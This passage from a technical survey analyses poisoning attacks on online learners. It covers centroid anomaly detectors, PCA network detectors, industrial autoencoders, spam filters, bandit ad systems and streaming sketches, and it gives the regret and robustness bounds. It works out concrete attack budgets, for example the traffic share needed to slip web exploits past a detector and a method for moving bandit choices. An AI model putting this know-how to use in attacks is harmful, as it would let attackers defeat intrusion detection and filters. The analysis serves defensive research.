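| PHP Include | 0.097 | 8.8% | 102 | 97 |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 | 15.2% | 196 | 179 |

All 20 exploits lay so close to the sphere that the exponential and linear formulas give nearly the same result. Even for the furthest one, WebDAV, the attacker would have needed only 17 more requests if the detector had kept every point. Keeping all the data would therefore have added little protection here, and the operator would have lost the ability to follow drift.

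Simulation results were consistent with the formula for the share of traffic the attacker needs. For the WebDAV exploit, the threshold is 15.2%, and the attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. For the WebAdmin exploit, the threshold is 5.5%, and the attack succeeded with 6% and failed with 4.5%.

How hard it is to supply 15% of the traffic depends on the size of the site. Kloft and Laskov argue that the cost would be exorbitant on highly visible sites, which is plausible if a site handles millions of requests an hour. But their server received only about 14,500 requests a day. An attacker could supply 15.2% of the total with about 2,600 requests a day, or fewer than two a minute. At a 16% share, the WebDAV exploit would get through in under five hours if the window held 1,000 requests, and in about two days if it held 10,000. A longer window would give this operator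 time to notice the attack but wouldn't stop it.

### Bursts, drift and false alarms

The ceiling applies when poisoned requests arrive at random among honest ones, at a constant rate. An attacker who chooses the timing can exceed it. Suppose they send 200 requests to the Fraunhofer server within 20 minutes, while about 200 honest ones arrive. The attacker's share is 1.4% over the day but 50% during the burst. With a window of 1,000, the centre moves by about 0.18 radii, which is enough for any of the 20 exploits. With a window of 10,000, it moves by only 0.02. A limit on traffic share therefore protects the detector only if it holds over periods much shorter than the window.

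A short window also makes the centre's movement more random, because a few poisoned requests in a row move it further. In a long attack with 10% of the traffic, Kloft and Laskov's bound on the variance allows a standard deviation of up to about 0.025 radii with a window of 1,000 and about 0.08 with a window of 100. The latter is large compared with a ceiling of 0.11. This variation helps the attacker, who needs the exploit to get through only once and can wait for a favourable moment.

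Kloft and Laskov also assume that honest traffic stays centred on $c_0$, so their analysis leaves out the drift that makes forgetting necessary. If the centre of honest traffic moves $m$ radii towards the exploit, the same calculation gives a ceiling of

$$m+\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

If honest requests drift 0.1 radii towards the WebDAV exploit, the attacker needs about 7% of the traffic instead of 15%. Drift in the opposite direction makes the attack harder. An operator therefore can't use the theory to work out a safe limit on the attacker's share of traffic without some idea of where honest traffic is heading.

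So far, the calculation has also treated every honest request as accepted. As the sphere moves, some honest requests fall outside it and no longer pull the centre back. The ones that drop out tend to be those furthest from the exploit, so those that remain lean towards it. Kloft and Laskov's remedy is a limit $\alpha$ on the fraction of honest requests that the detector may reject. If the fraction exceeds the limit, the operator goes back to a safe earlier version of the detector. The expected displacement then satisfies

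$$E(D_i)\le\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}.$$

If the attacker supplies 10% of the traffic and $\alpha$ is 0.5%, the ceiling rises only from 0.111 to 0.117. Kloft and Laskov found that a limit of 0.5% was high enough not to interrupt normal operation on the Fraunhofer data.

One suggestion is to collect new data for a period such as 24 hours before the detector learns from it, so that the false alarm rate can be estimated reliably. The delay makes the detector slower to follow drift. Legitimate changes in traffic also push requests outside the sphere, so a sudden one could raise the false alarm rate above the limit and undo updates that the detector needs.

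### Raising the dose slowly

The attack moves the centroid gradually. Later poisoned points lie so far from the original centre that the detector would have rejected them at the start, but it accepts them because earlier points have already moved the sphere. Researchers call this a boiling frog attack, after the fable of a frog that doesn't notice the water slowly heating up.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues tested it on a detector for whole computer networks in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008). Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most. The detector treats the four strongest directions in a network's traffic as normal and raises an alarm when they leave a large part of a measurement unexplained.

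The data came from Abilene, a US research network with 12 main nodes. It included measurements for each of 54 links every five minutes, or 2,016 per link each week. The attacker controlled one node and planned to flood a route through the network with traffic. In the week before the flood, the attacker sent junk traffic along the same route. This made traffic on the route vary so much that PCA then treated large swings there as normal.

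Rubinstein and colleagues compared two ways of adding junk traffic. The simpler method randomly added either a fixed amount or nothing. The other added more when the route was already busier than average, which required the attacker to know the current traffic on their own link. This second method hid the flood more often.

Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of the floods. Raising traffic along the route by an average of 4% doubled that rate, and raising it by 10% brought it to 24%. When the attacker instead increased the volume gradually, by 5% each week, the flood had a 50% chance of going undetected after three weeks. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* describes the same trade-off, in which the attacker needs much less junk traffic but the attack takes moderately longer.

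The detector's short memory probably helped the attacker. If it learns from a single week of data, an attacker can contaminate all of its training data for one route within that week. If it learned from eight weeks, a week of junk would make up only an eighth of the data. The 2008 experiments did not establish how much the longer memory would help. Unlike the centroid detector, this one has no proven limit on how much an attacker can achieve. Rubinstein and colleagues tested a simple defence, increasing the number of directions that count as normal, but it didn't help. They planned to try more robust forms of PCA, and *Antidote* (2009), by Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, presented a defence for this type of detector.

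These attacks require unusual access, since few attackers control a main node of a national network. But they involve little traffic, and ordinary growth could explain an increase of 5% a week for three weeks.

Other detectors require separate calculations. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a Purdue University dissertation, estimates the smallest number of poisoned samples an attacker should expect to need against three common methods, and compares these estimates with the numbers needed on standard test data.

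### Industrial plants

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, found a much more reassuring result for detectors that protect industrial plants. Their detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. They trained it on sequences of normal sensor readings and machine states, so it reconstructs normal behaviour well and unfamiliar behaviour badly. A large reconstruction error raises an alarm.

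The attacker in the study controls a sensor and wants to report, for example, that a full tank is almost empty, so that the plant keeps filling it until it overflows. The detector would flag this reading because it doesn't fit the plant's normal physical behaviour, so the attacker first sends a series of smaller false readings. Each retraining should then make the detector more likely to accept the next reading in the series.

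Kravchik and Shabtai assume a white-box attacker who also knows the retraining schedule. But the operator retrains only on data that raised no alarm, so every poisoned reading must escape detection. The final detector must also accept the planned attack without raising false alarms on normal data.

They wrote two algorithms to find suitable readings. One interpolates to build a gradual path towards the attack. The other traces the training process backwards to calculate how changing a poisoned reading would affect the final detector, then improves the reading step by step. Both hid attacks in some tests, but only for a few types and sizes of attack. On SWaT, a widely used dataset from a small water-treatment plant built for research, the detector withstood poisoning for all ten relevant attacks.

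Several differences could explain why this detector resisted the attack when the others failed. Kloft and Laskov's exploits lay at most 0.18 radii outside the sphere, whereas a full tank with a sensor reading of empty is a large departure from normal. The centroid detector also has only one centre, and every accepted point on the side nearer the exploit moves the centre towards it. An autoencoder learns the relationships among many signals, so if the attacker falsifies the water level, the pumps and valves still provide evidence about the real one.

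The studies also measured success differently. Rubinstein and colleagues counted how often a flood went unnoticed, so a rise from 4% to 24% was a success for the attacker even though the detector still caught about three floods in four. Kravchik and Shabtai counted an attack as successful only if the detector raised no alarm on either the attack or the normal data.

Keeping old data may also have made the detector harder to poison. In Kravchik and Shabtai's formulation, the detector trains on the original and poisoned data together, so new readings never displace the old ones. The poison has to change the network's behaviour while the original recordings counteract it. Rubinstein and colleagues' attacker, by contrast, could contaminate a whole week of training data on one route. If a plant discarded its older recordings at each retraining, its detector would probably be easier to poison than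 the SWaT result suggests.

Kravchik and Shabtai's result is also weaker evidence than a proof. They showed that two search algorithms failed on ten attacks, and a better one might have succeeded. Kloft and Laskov's ceiling, by contrast, applies to every possible attack within their assumptions.

In 2022, Kravchik and colleagues used the same two approaches again and reported that they effectively hid attacks from neural-network detectors, which gives some reason for caution. They added two more real-world datasets and tested whether poison designed for one network also worked on others. Their detector raised an alarm only if the error stayed above the threshold for a whole series of readings, which reduces false alarms but lets an attacker exceed the threshold briefly.

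Kravchik and colleagues also ran the interpolation attack on a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant. In a running plant, unlike in a recorded dataset, the controller responds to false readings. If a sensor falsely reports a low level, the controller may open a valve, and the other sensors then register the change. This response can make the poison easier to detect and less effective, and they describe it as a particular challenge for attackers. The attacker in Kloft and Laskov's study didn't face this problem, because a web server's ordinary visitors don't change their behaviour when someone sends it odd requests.

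## What do worst-case guarantees for online learning promise?

Kloft and Laskov's ceiling applies only while honest requests stay centred on one point. The standard guarantees of online learning theory hold for any sequence of examples, even one that an opponent makes up as the learner goes along. They don't solve the problem of poisoning, however, because they compare the learner with the best predictor for the data it received, and an attacker supplies part of that data.

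### Regret and mistake bounds

Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed predictor on the same stream. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) extends this definition to a comparison with any fixed model $u$:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T(u)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(w_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(u).$$

Here $w_t$ is the model just before example $t$ arrives, and $\ell_t$ is the loss on that example. If regret grows more slowly than $T$ for every $u$, the learner's average loss ends up no worse than that of the best fixed model.

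Online gradient descent achieves this under three conditions. The loss must be convex, as the logistic loss is. The permitted models must lie within a distance $D$ of each other, and no gradient may be longer than $L$. If a step takes the weights outside the permitted region, the algorithm moves them back to the nearest permitted point. Each update with learning rate $\eta$ then satisfies

$$\lVert w_{t+1}-u\rVert^2\le\lVert w_t-u\rVert^2-2\eta\,\big(\ell_t(w_t)-\ell_t(u)\big)+\eta^2L^2.$$

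When the model does much worse than $u$ on an example, the update moves it closer to $u$. The distance starts at $D$ or less and can't fall below zero, so this can't happen too often. Adding up the inequalities gives a regret of at most $D^2/(2\eta)+\eta L^2T/2$, and the learning rate $\eta=D/(L\sqrt T)$ turns this into

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T(u)\le DL\sqrt{T}.$$

With $D=L=1$, the regret is at most 100 after 10,000 examples, or 0.01 per example, and at most 0.001 per example after a million. The bound holds wherever the examples come from, and the textbook shows that no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

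A mistake bound limits the number of wrong answers instead of the loss. *A Computational Separation between Private Learning and Online Learning* (2020) reviews Littlestone's model, in which some fixed rule labels every example correctly and an opponent chooses the order of the examples. The bound is the largest number of mistakes the learner can make in any order. The oldest example is the bound for the Perceptron, which adds $y\,x$ to its weights whenever it misclassifies an example $x$ with label $y$. The survey *Online Learning* (2018) states that the Perceptron makes at most $(R/\gamma)^2$ mistakes if some linear classifier separates the classes with margin $\gamma$ and no example is longer than $R$.

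Wang and colleagues' artificial problem with 10,000 features has $R=1$ and $\gamma=0.01$, so the Perceptron makes at most 10,000 mistakes on its honest data, however long the stream. Clean-label poisoning couldn't raise that number if the attacker's examples respected the same length and margin. False labels can, because no classifier then fits the whole stream. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2013), in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, therefore state bounds relative to the performance of any linear separator. One such bound, which appears in *Ahpatron* (2023), is

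$$\text{mistakes}\le 2L_T(f)+\lVert f\rVert^2,$$

where $L_T(f)$ is the total hinge loss of a classifier $f$, a loss that grows the further an example lies on the wrong side. In the same problem, take the classifier with a weight of 1 on every feature, which fits all the honest data. Each poisoned example costs it about 33, so the attacker's 100,000 examples raise the bound to about 6.5 million mistakes. The stream has only 1.1 million examples, so the bound is true but useless.

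### The benchmark comes from the poisoned stream

Suppose the spam filter estimates how likely one company's mail is to be spam by averaging all the verdicts so far, and its loss is the squared error. The textbook proves that this rule's regret is at most $4+4\ln T$ for any sequence of $T$ verdicts, which is about 41 for 10,000 verdicts.

If a competitor fakes 6,000 of the 10,000 verdicts, spread evenly, the estimate settles near 0.6 and the filter sends the company's honest mail to spam. The regret is still at most 41, a nearly perfect result by this measure, because 0.6 is also the best fixed estimate for this stream. An estimate of zero would be correct for every message, but its total loss would be 6,000, compared with about 2,400 for 0.6.

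That attack requires most of the company's traffic. Misleading a learner that has to follow recent data takes far fewer false labels. Suppose the filter labels 10,000 messages as A (legitimate) or B (spam), and the correct label is always A. The competitor gets messages 5,001 to 5,060 labeled B, so 60 of the labels in one stretch of 100 are false. One version of the filter gives the most common label in the whole stream so far, and another gives the most common label of the last 100 messages. Ties go to A.

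| Filter follows | Honest messages judged to be spam | Mistakes according to the labels it received | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stream | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| The last 100 messages | 59 | 101 | 41 |

The filter with the long memory has received 5,000 A labels when the attack starts, so 60 B labels don't change its answer. The filter that uses only the last 100 labels switches to B once 51 of them are false, and it keeps answering B for 50 messages after the attack ends. The attacker supplied 0.6% of the labels. If the same 60 labels had been spread evenly over the stream, no window would have contained more than one of them.

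The damage barely shows in regret over the whole stream, because 41 extra mistakes are only 0.4% of the messages. Some guarantees instead limit regret on every contiguous stretch of messages, known as adaptive regret. On messages 5,001 to 5,100, always answering B gives 40 mistakes and always answering A gives 60, so the filter that correctly stayed with A has a regret of 20 on that stretch. A stricter guarantee of this kind therefore pushes the learner towards the attacker's answer.

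Low regret does offer some protection when the attacker has few examples and one fixed model suits all the honest ones. If the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1 and the attacker controls $k$ of them, then

$$\sum_{t\ \text{honest}}\big(\ell_t(w_t)-\ell_t(u)\big)\le\mathrm{Regret}_T(u)+k,$$

because the poisoned examples can offset at most $k$ of excess loss elsewhere. With a regret of 100 and 60 poisoned examples, the excess loss on honest data is at most 160 out of 10,000. This limits the total but not where it falls. All 160 could fall on one company, and the contractor who wanted to hide a rival's bid needed the filter to make only one mistake.

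Timing matters for the long-memory filter too. If the 60 false labels arrive at the very start, it judges the next 60 honest messages to be spam. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives a randomised rule with a guarantee for every possible timing. The rule keeps a weight for each fixed predictor, multiplies the weight by $1-\varepsilon$ after a wrong answer, and picks a predictor at random in proportion to the weights. If the best of $N$ predictors makes $M$ mistakes, the expected number is at most

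$$(1+\varepsilon)M+\frac{\ln N}{\varepsilon}.$$

With two predictors, 60 false labels and $\varepsilon=0.11$, the bound is about 73 mistakes. This guarantee requires the random choice, because an attacker who can foresee every answer can always supply the opposite label. The book proves that no deterministic rule can guarantee fewer than $2M$ mistakes.

These calculations also rely on a limit to the loss from any one example. van Erven, Sachs and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers*, remove that limit for the attacker's examples. They define robust regret, which counts only the rounds that aren't outliers, and place a filter in front of the learner. The filter remembers the $k+1$ longest gradients so far and discards an example whose gradient is more than twice as long as the shortest of them. At least one of the $k+1$ is honest, so nothing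 longer than twice the largest honest gradient ever reaches the model. If $G$ is the length of that honest gradient, robust regret with online gradient descent is at most

$$2DG\left(\sqrt T+2k+\sqrt k+2\right).$$

Over 10,000 rounds, 60 outliers raise the bound from $204\,DG$ to about $460\,DG$. The filter probably wouldn't remove any of the 60 false labels in the mail example, because a mislabelled message of ordinary length has a gradient of ordinary length. The bound still covers them through its terms in $k$.

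van Erven and colleagues also prove that a cost proportional to $k$ is unavoidable, even if all the clean data come from one distribution. About $\sqrt T$ outliers leave the growth rate unchanged, which is 1% of a stream of 10,000 but only 0.1% of a stream of a million. An attacker with a constant traffic share eventually exceeds any such allowance. They found an exception for outliers that are simply the most extreme draws from a fixed distribution, but an attacker has no reason to send extreme examples.

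### Guarantees for a changing world

All these results compare the learner with a fixed model, which is a poor standard when the data drift. Suppose the company's mail is legitimate for the first half of the stream, and then criminals take over its server and send only spam. The best fixed estimate of the probability of spam is 0.5, with an average squared error of 0.25. A filter that predicts 0.5 for every message therefore has no regret, even though its predictions don't distinguish spam from legitimate mail.

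Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, use an example with the same arithmetic to argue for a harder benchmark, the best model at each moment. The result is known as dynamic regret:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(w_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min_w f_t(w).$$

Here $f_t$ is the cost function at time $t$, and the learner sees only a noisy version of its value or gradient. No learner can keep up with arbitrary change, so they limit the total change with a variation budget $V_T$:

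$$\sum_{t=2}^{T}\max_w\lvert f_t(w)-f_{t-1}(w)\rvert\le V_T.$$

In the mail example, the takeover of the server uses exactly 1 unit of the budget. With convex costs and noisy gradients, the best achievable dynamic regret grows as $V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, compared with $\sqrt T$ when nothing changes. If the costs are strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards at least as fast as some parabola, it grows as $\sqrt{V_TT}$, compared with $\log T$ when nothing changes. If the budget grows in proportion to $T$, as it does under steady drift, however slow, then so does the regret of every learner.

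Their method is to take an ordinary online learner and restart it after every $\Delta$ rounds. If the ordinary learner's regret over $\Delta$ rounds is $\sqrt\Delta$, the dynamic regret is at most about

$$\frac{T}{\sqrt\Delta}+2\Delta V_T.$$

With longer batches, the learner loses less from starting from scratch but more from relying on old data. For $T=10{,}000$ and a budget of 2, the best batch length is about 116 rounds. With a budget of 16 it is about 29, so allowing eight times as much change cuts the learner's memory to a quarter. As with the window in anomaly detection, a shorter memory lets an attacker move the model sooner. An operator who uses the theory to set the batch length $\Delta$ also sets how many consecutive false labels it takes to change the model's answer, although the formula has no term for an attacker.

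### Can a budget separate drift from corruption?

A variation budget limits how much the cost functions can change, whatever the cause. Besbes and colleagues note that their analysis also covers an opponent who chooses each cost function after watching the learner, as long as the total change stays within the budget. If each label counts as the filter's cost function at that moment, the 60 consecutive B labels use 2 units of the budget, one when they start and one when they stop. Sixty isolated B labels would use 120 units, yet only the consecutive ones fool a filter with a window of 100.

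Refinements of the measure don't remove this problem. Chen, Wang and Wang (2017), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization under $L_{p,q}$-Variation Measures*, propose a version that assigns less variation to changes confined to short periods, and a burst of fake reports is such a change. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) extends budgets to nonconvex losses by adding up changes in the gradient. It interprets the total as a few abrupt shifts or many small ones, and an attacker can produce either.

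A learner also lowers its dynamic regret by following the attacker. The best model at each moment of the poisoned stream outputs B for exactly 60 messages. A learner that did the same would have zero dynamic regret but would misclassify 60 honest messages.

Barik, Krishna and Tan (2024), in *LEARN*, give drift and corruption separate terms. They measure drift by the path length $P$, the total distance that the best model for the clean data travels, and corruption by the number $k$ of rounds that the attacker alters. The learner isn't told $k$ or which rounds are corrupt. For strongly convex losses and a bounded set of models, they prove that dynamic regret on the clean rounds is at most of order

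$$\sqrt{P\,T}+k.$$

Their algorithm replaces each loss $f$ with one that levels off when $f$ is large, which multiplies the gradient by

$$\frac{e^{-f/a}}{b+e^{-f/a}}.$$

With both constants set to 1, an example with almost no loss keeps half its gradient, while one with a loss of 5 keeps less than 1%. False data that produce a high loss therefore hardly change the model. Sudden real drift also produces high losses, so the algorithm suppresses its influence too. One of the bounds contains the factor $1+b\,e^{B/a}$, where $B$ is the largest loss on a clean round. With the same constants, this factor is about 149 if $B$ is 5 and about 22,000 if $B$ is 10. The guarantee is therefore informative only if the loss on clean data is never very large.

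The formula has separate terms for drift and corruption, but the algorithm doesn't have to tell them apart. Consider the 60 B labels again, with squared error as the loss. If the labels are false, $P$ is 0 and $k$ is 60, so the bound is of order 60. If criminals really did use the company's server for 60 messages, $P$ is 2 and $k$ is 0, so the bound is of order 141. The guarantee can hold in both cases because each bound allows the filter to be wrong about all 60 messages.

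Other recent work either doesn't separate honest drift from sabotage or uses the structure of the problem to do so. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) studies learners that must respect limits that may change over time, such as a spending cap. It measures that change by a "corruption level", the distance from a fictitious uncorrupted constraint, so honest drift and sabotage count alike. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026), rewards may change in any way from round to round, but each must be a linear function of the chosen action's features. Corruption may break that rule, so the analysis can't simply treat it as more drift, but an attacker's changes would be indistinguishable from drift if they stayed linear.

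### Attacks on learners that see only their own choices

A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and learns only the reward of the one it chose. An ad system is a typical case, because it observes whether a user clicked the ad it showed but not whether the user would have clicked another. The algorithm has to balance trying uncertain ads against showing the one that has done best so far. Its regret is the reward it lost by not always choosing the best arm.

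*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) shows how an attacker can exploit a learner's low regret. The attacker wants the algorithm to choose one particular inferior arm. After each choice, the attacker sees the arm and its reward and may alter the reward before the algorithm receives it. The attack cost is the sum of the sizes of these alterations.

Suppose first that the attacker knows every arm's average reward. Whenever the algorithm chooses an arm other than the target, the attacker lowers the reward by slightly more than that arm's advantage over the target, so the target looks best. An algorithm with low regret soon learns to choose the other arms rarely, so the attacker rarely has to intervene. If regret grows as $\log T$ over $T$ rounds, so does the total amount by which the attacker lowers rewards, and the algorithm chooses the target in almost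 all rounds. Raising the target's reward instead would require a much larger total change, because the attacker would have to intervene every time the algorithm chose the target.

An attacker seldom knows the averages, so the attack by Jun and colleagues estimates them from the rewards seen so far. When the algorithm tries an arm other than the target, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that arm's running average a safe margin below the target's. Jun and colleagues prove that this works against two common algorithms, $\epsilon$-greedy and UCB. The $\epsilon$-greedy algorithm usually chooses the arm with the best average and occasionally a random one. UCB adds a bonus to each arm's average, and the bonus shrinks as the algorithm tries that arm more often.

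For UCB, the bound on how much an attacker changes the rewards in total grows slowly with the number of rounds. Suppose two arms have average rewards that differ by 0.1, the rewards vary randomly by about 0.1, and the attacker uses a margin of 0.1. With 95% probability, UCB chooses the better arm at most 85 times in 10,000 rounds, and the attacker changes the rewards by at most about 36 in total. Over a million rounds, those limits rise only to 126 choices and a total change of about 50.

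*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) gives an attack on UCB whose total change to the rewards grows even more slowly, as $\sqrt{\log T}$, and proves the first lower bound on the total change such an attack needs. In principle, the attacker doesn't even need to know the algorithm. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) studies attacks on algorithms built for worst-case rewards and assumes only that the attacker knows how fast the algorithm's regret grows.

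Getting access is harder for the attacker than making the required changes, because the attacker must be able to change any user's reward. Jun and colleagues consider this possible where a large system matches rewards to choices or passes them between its parts. ByteDance's Monolith has such a matching step, but an outsider would first have to break into it. A more ordinary attacker runs a bot that repeatedly triggers a rival's ad without clicking. This makes the ad look unpopular, and the bot needs only its own page views to do it. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) gives this example of click fraud as a reason to build more robust algorithms.

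### Bandit algorithms that tolerate corruption

Lykouris and colleagues start from an algorithm that tries all arms in turn and permanently drops an arm once its average is clearly below another's. By corrupting a number of early rounds proportional to $\log T$, an attacker can make it drop the best arm, and it never recovers. They measure corruption by

$$C=\sum_{t}\max_a\lvert r^t(a)-r^t_S(a)\rvert,$$

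where $r^t_S(a)$ is the honest reward of arm $a$ in round $t$ and $r^t(a)$ is the altered one.

Their defence runs several copies of the algorithm in layers. In each round it picks one layer at random, and only that layer chooses an arm and learns from the result. It picks the fast layers often, so they soon find an arm that looks best. It picks the slow layers rarely, so they receive little of the corruption. A layer that runs in 1% of rounds gets about 1 unit of corruption when the total is 100. Whenever a slow layer drops an arm, all the faster ones drop it too, which corrects their early errors.

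The algorithm doesn't need to know $C$, and its regret grows in proportion to $C$. Lykouris and colleagues prove that this can't be improved without giving up logarithmic regret on clean data. Their bound multiplies $C$ by the number of arms and by logarithmic factors. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) presents an improved algorithm, also without knowledge of $C$. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) lists a 2021 algorithm by Zimmert and Seldin whose regret is of order

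$$C+\sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0}\frac{\log T}{\Delta_a},$$

where $\Delta_a$ is the gap between the average rewards of the best arm and arm $a$. Adding corruption to the ordinary regret, instead of multiplying the two, has become the standard target, according to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026). For contextual bandits, which also use information such as the reader's location, it gives the best known form as $d\sqrt T+dC$ with $d$ features.

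These bounds guarantee small regret when $C$ is small, but that doesn't rule out the logarithmic attack, because the two lines of work count corruption differently. In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, the attacker knows how likely the algorithm is to choose each arm but must alter the rewards before it chooses. Suppose an algorithm chooses a certain arm in 1% of 10,000 rounds, and an attacker wants its reward to be 0.1 lower each time. An attacker who sees the choice first alters only those 100 rewards, by a total of 10. One who can't see it has to lower the arm's reward in every round, which makes $C$ equal to 1,000. A guarantee in terms of $C$ is therefore weaker against someone who sees the choices, as an attacker inside the logging system would. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* considers an attacker who sees both the choice and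 its uncorrupted reward, though its algorithm must be given the corruption budget.

A regret of order $C$ can also be too large to be useful when the arms are close together. Suppose users click one ad on 3% of views and another on 2%. Bots that supply 1% of a million views can create a corruption of up to 10,000, and showing the worse ad every time would lose the same number of clicks. The guarantee can therefore hold even if the attacker gets the worse ad shown every time, although 99% of the views are honest. It is useful only when the attacker's share of traffic is well below the gap in click rates, and in advertising these gaps are often tiny.

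### Summaries that an attacker can query

Services also run simpler algorithms on their streams, for example to count how many different senders wrote today or to find the most frequent ones. A streaming algorithm does this in far less memory than a full list would take, usually by using random numbers. The classical accuracy proofs assume that the stream doesn't depend on those numbers. *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption. Its attacker sees the algorithm's answer after every item, uses it to choose the next item, and wins if any answer is wrong by more than a factor of $1\pm\varepsilon$.

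A simplified version of a well-known algorithm, the AMS sketch, shows what the attacker gains. The algorithm estimates the sum of the squared frequencies of all items. It gives each item a secret random sign (+1 or −1), adds that sign to a counter whenever the item arrives, and reports the square of the counter. An attacker sends one item and then another. If the report goes from 1 to 0, the two items have opposite signs. The attacker can then alternate between them until each has been sent 1,000 times, which keeps the report at 0 or 1 while the true value reaches 2,000,000. Real versions combine many counters, but Ben-Eliezer and colleagues prove that these versions also fail against an attacker who can only add items.

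A deterministic algorithm has no secret for an attacker to discover, but for many of these tasks it needs memory proportional to the number of possible items. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues propose a method that uses less memory, called sketch switching. The service runs several independent copies of a randomised algorithm and publishes a rounded answer from one of them. It changes the published answer only when the estimate has moved by a factor of about $1+\varepsilon$, and then it switches to a copy whose answers the attacker hasn't seen. The number of copies depends on the flip number, which is how many times the true answer can change by that factor. A count that grows from one sender to a million can rise by 10% only about 145 times. For counting distinct items, an optimised version needs on the order of $\frac1\varepsilon\log\frac1\varepsilon$ times as much memory as the best ordinary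 algorithm. If the attacker has limited computing power, standard cryptography makes the extra memory almost negligible.

This guarantee is that the algorithm accurately describes the stream it received, including attack traffic. If a spammer registers 1,000 fake senders, a robust counter includes all 1,000. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues report earlier work in which a slightly enlarged random sample stays representative even when an attacker watches it. A mail provider that trains on such a sample gets about the same share of poisoned data as the full stream contains.

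The small flip number also depends on counts never falling. Once items can be removed, an attacker can push the answer up and down indefinitely, and the known methods need more memory for each flip they allow. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues cover deletions only within limits. A count of the last hour's mail constantly drops old items, so an operator who wants a summary that follows drift can't simply rely on the low-memory guarantee for counts that never fall.

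## What can an attacker know about a model that keeps changing?

Most guarantees in online learning theory hold whatever the attacker knows, but the success of an attack in an experiment depends heavily on what the researchers let the attacker see. A spammer who plans to poison a filter has to predict how the filter will react to each message and what legitimate mail will arrive in the meantime. The main studies differ in how much of this information they give the attacker. Most of them concern poisoning, but *Online Adversarial Attacks* (Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues, 2021) studies evasion on a stream, where the attacker alters some of the inputs before they reach a model that never updates.

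| Study | Knowledge of the stream | Knowledge of the model and update rule | Power over the data | Can the clean stream drift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Chaudhuri | All of it, including the future | Both, plus any defences | Alters up to $K$ examples | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Everything so far | Both | Alters any example, at a price | No |
| Kloft and Laskov | All training data so far | Both, exactly | Adds points but can't alter any | No |
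| Bose and colleagues | Everything so far | Both, including every past version | Supplies each example with a fixed probability | No |
| Mladenovic and colleagues | Each input as it arrives, and the length of the stream | Usually only a surrogate | Alters up to $k$ inputs | No, the order is random |

None of the five allows for drift in the clean stream. Yet Kloft and Laskov write that most anomaly detectors have to deal with changing data, and Wang and Chaudhuri's example of a fully online learner is a tool that predicts stock prices.

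The attackers' powers over the data are also hard to compare, because altering 10 examples is different from adding 10, and penalizing each alteration is different from limiting how many are allowed. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* measures how much the attacker may change in each attack, and calls an attack bounded if that amount grows more slowly than the number of tasks.

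Assuming a very well-informed attacker makes sense when proving that a defence works. Bose and colleagues concede that an attacker who sees every version of the model may seem unrealistic, but they want an upper limit on the harm, and one that holds against this attacker also holds against any who knows less. They add that an attacker can sometimes work out a model's hidden parameters from its answers alone. But the same assumption exaggerates the danger in a demonstration of an attack. Wang and Chaudhuri's experiments show what someone could do after reading the whole stream in advance, and a spammer who has to guess tomorrow's mail may achieve much less.

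Defenders also have to guess, because they seldom know the distribution of the clean data in advance. Bose and colleagues need that distribution to calculate their limit for a given model, so they choose the learner's settings by averaging over many simulated distributions.

### How well the attacker has to know the model

Kloft and Laskov justify their assumptions by Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everyone knows how it works. The principle covers the detection method but not its current state. An attacker who infers that state from the server's traffic learns only the approximate centre, whereas their analysis assumes the attacker knows it exactly.

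For this detector, the difference turns out to be small. Suppose the attacker's estimate of the centre is wrong by at most $e$ radii. A poisoned point placed $1-e$ radii beyond the estimated centre is certain to be inside the sphere, and it is at least $1-2e$ radii beyond the true centre in the attacker's direction. With average-out, the attacker can then still reach an expected displacement of at least

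$$(1-2e)\,\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

With 10% of the traffic and an error of 0.1 radii, that is 0.089 radii instead of 0.111. For the WebDAV exploit, the attacker would need at most about 18% of the traffic instead of 15%.

Forgetting also makes a model easier to copy. In the mail example, a competitor who knows the update rule and sees every verdict can copy $\theta$ starting from any guess. Each verdict moves both estimates a tenth of the way towards the same value, so the gap between them shrinks by 10%. After 44 verdicts, less than 1% of the original gap remains. If the filter instead averaged all its verdicts and had already received 1,000, the competitor would have to watch another 99,000 to get as close. A competitor who sees only their own reports can't use this method, but someone with access to the provider's traffic could.

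### Predicting the honest data

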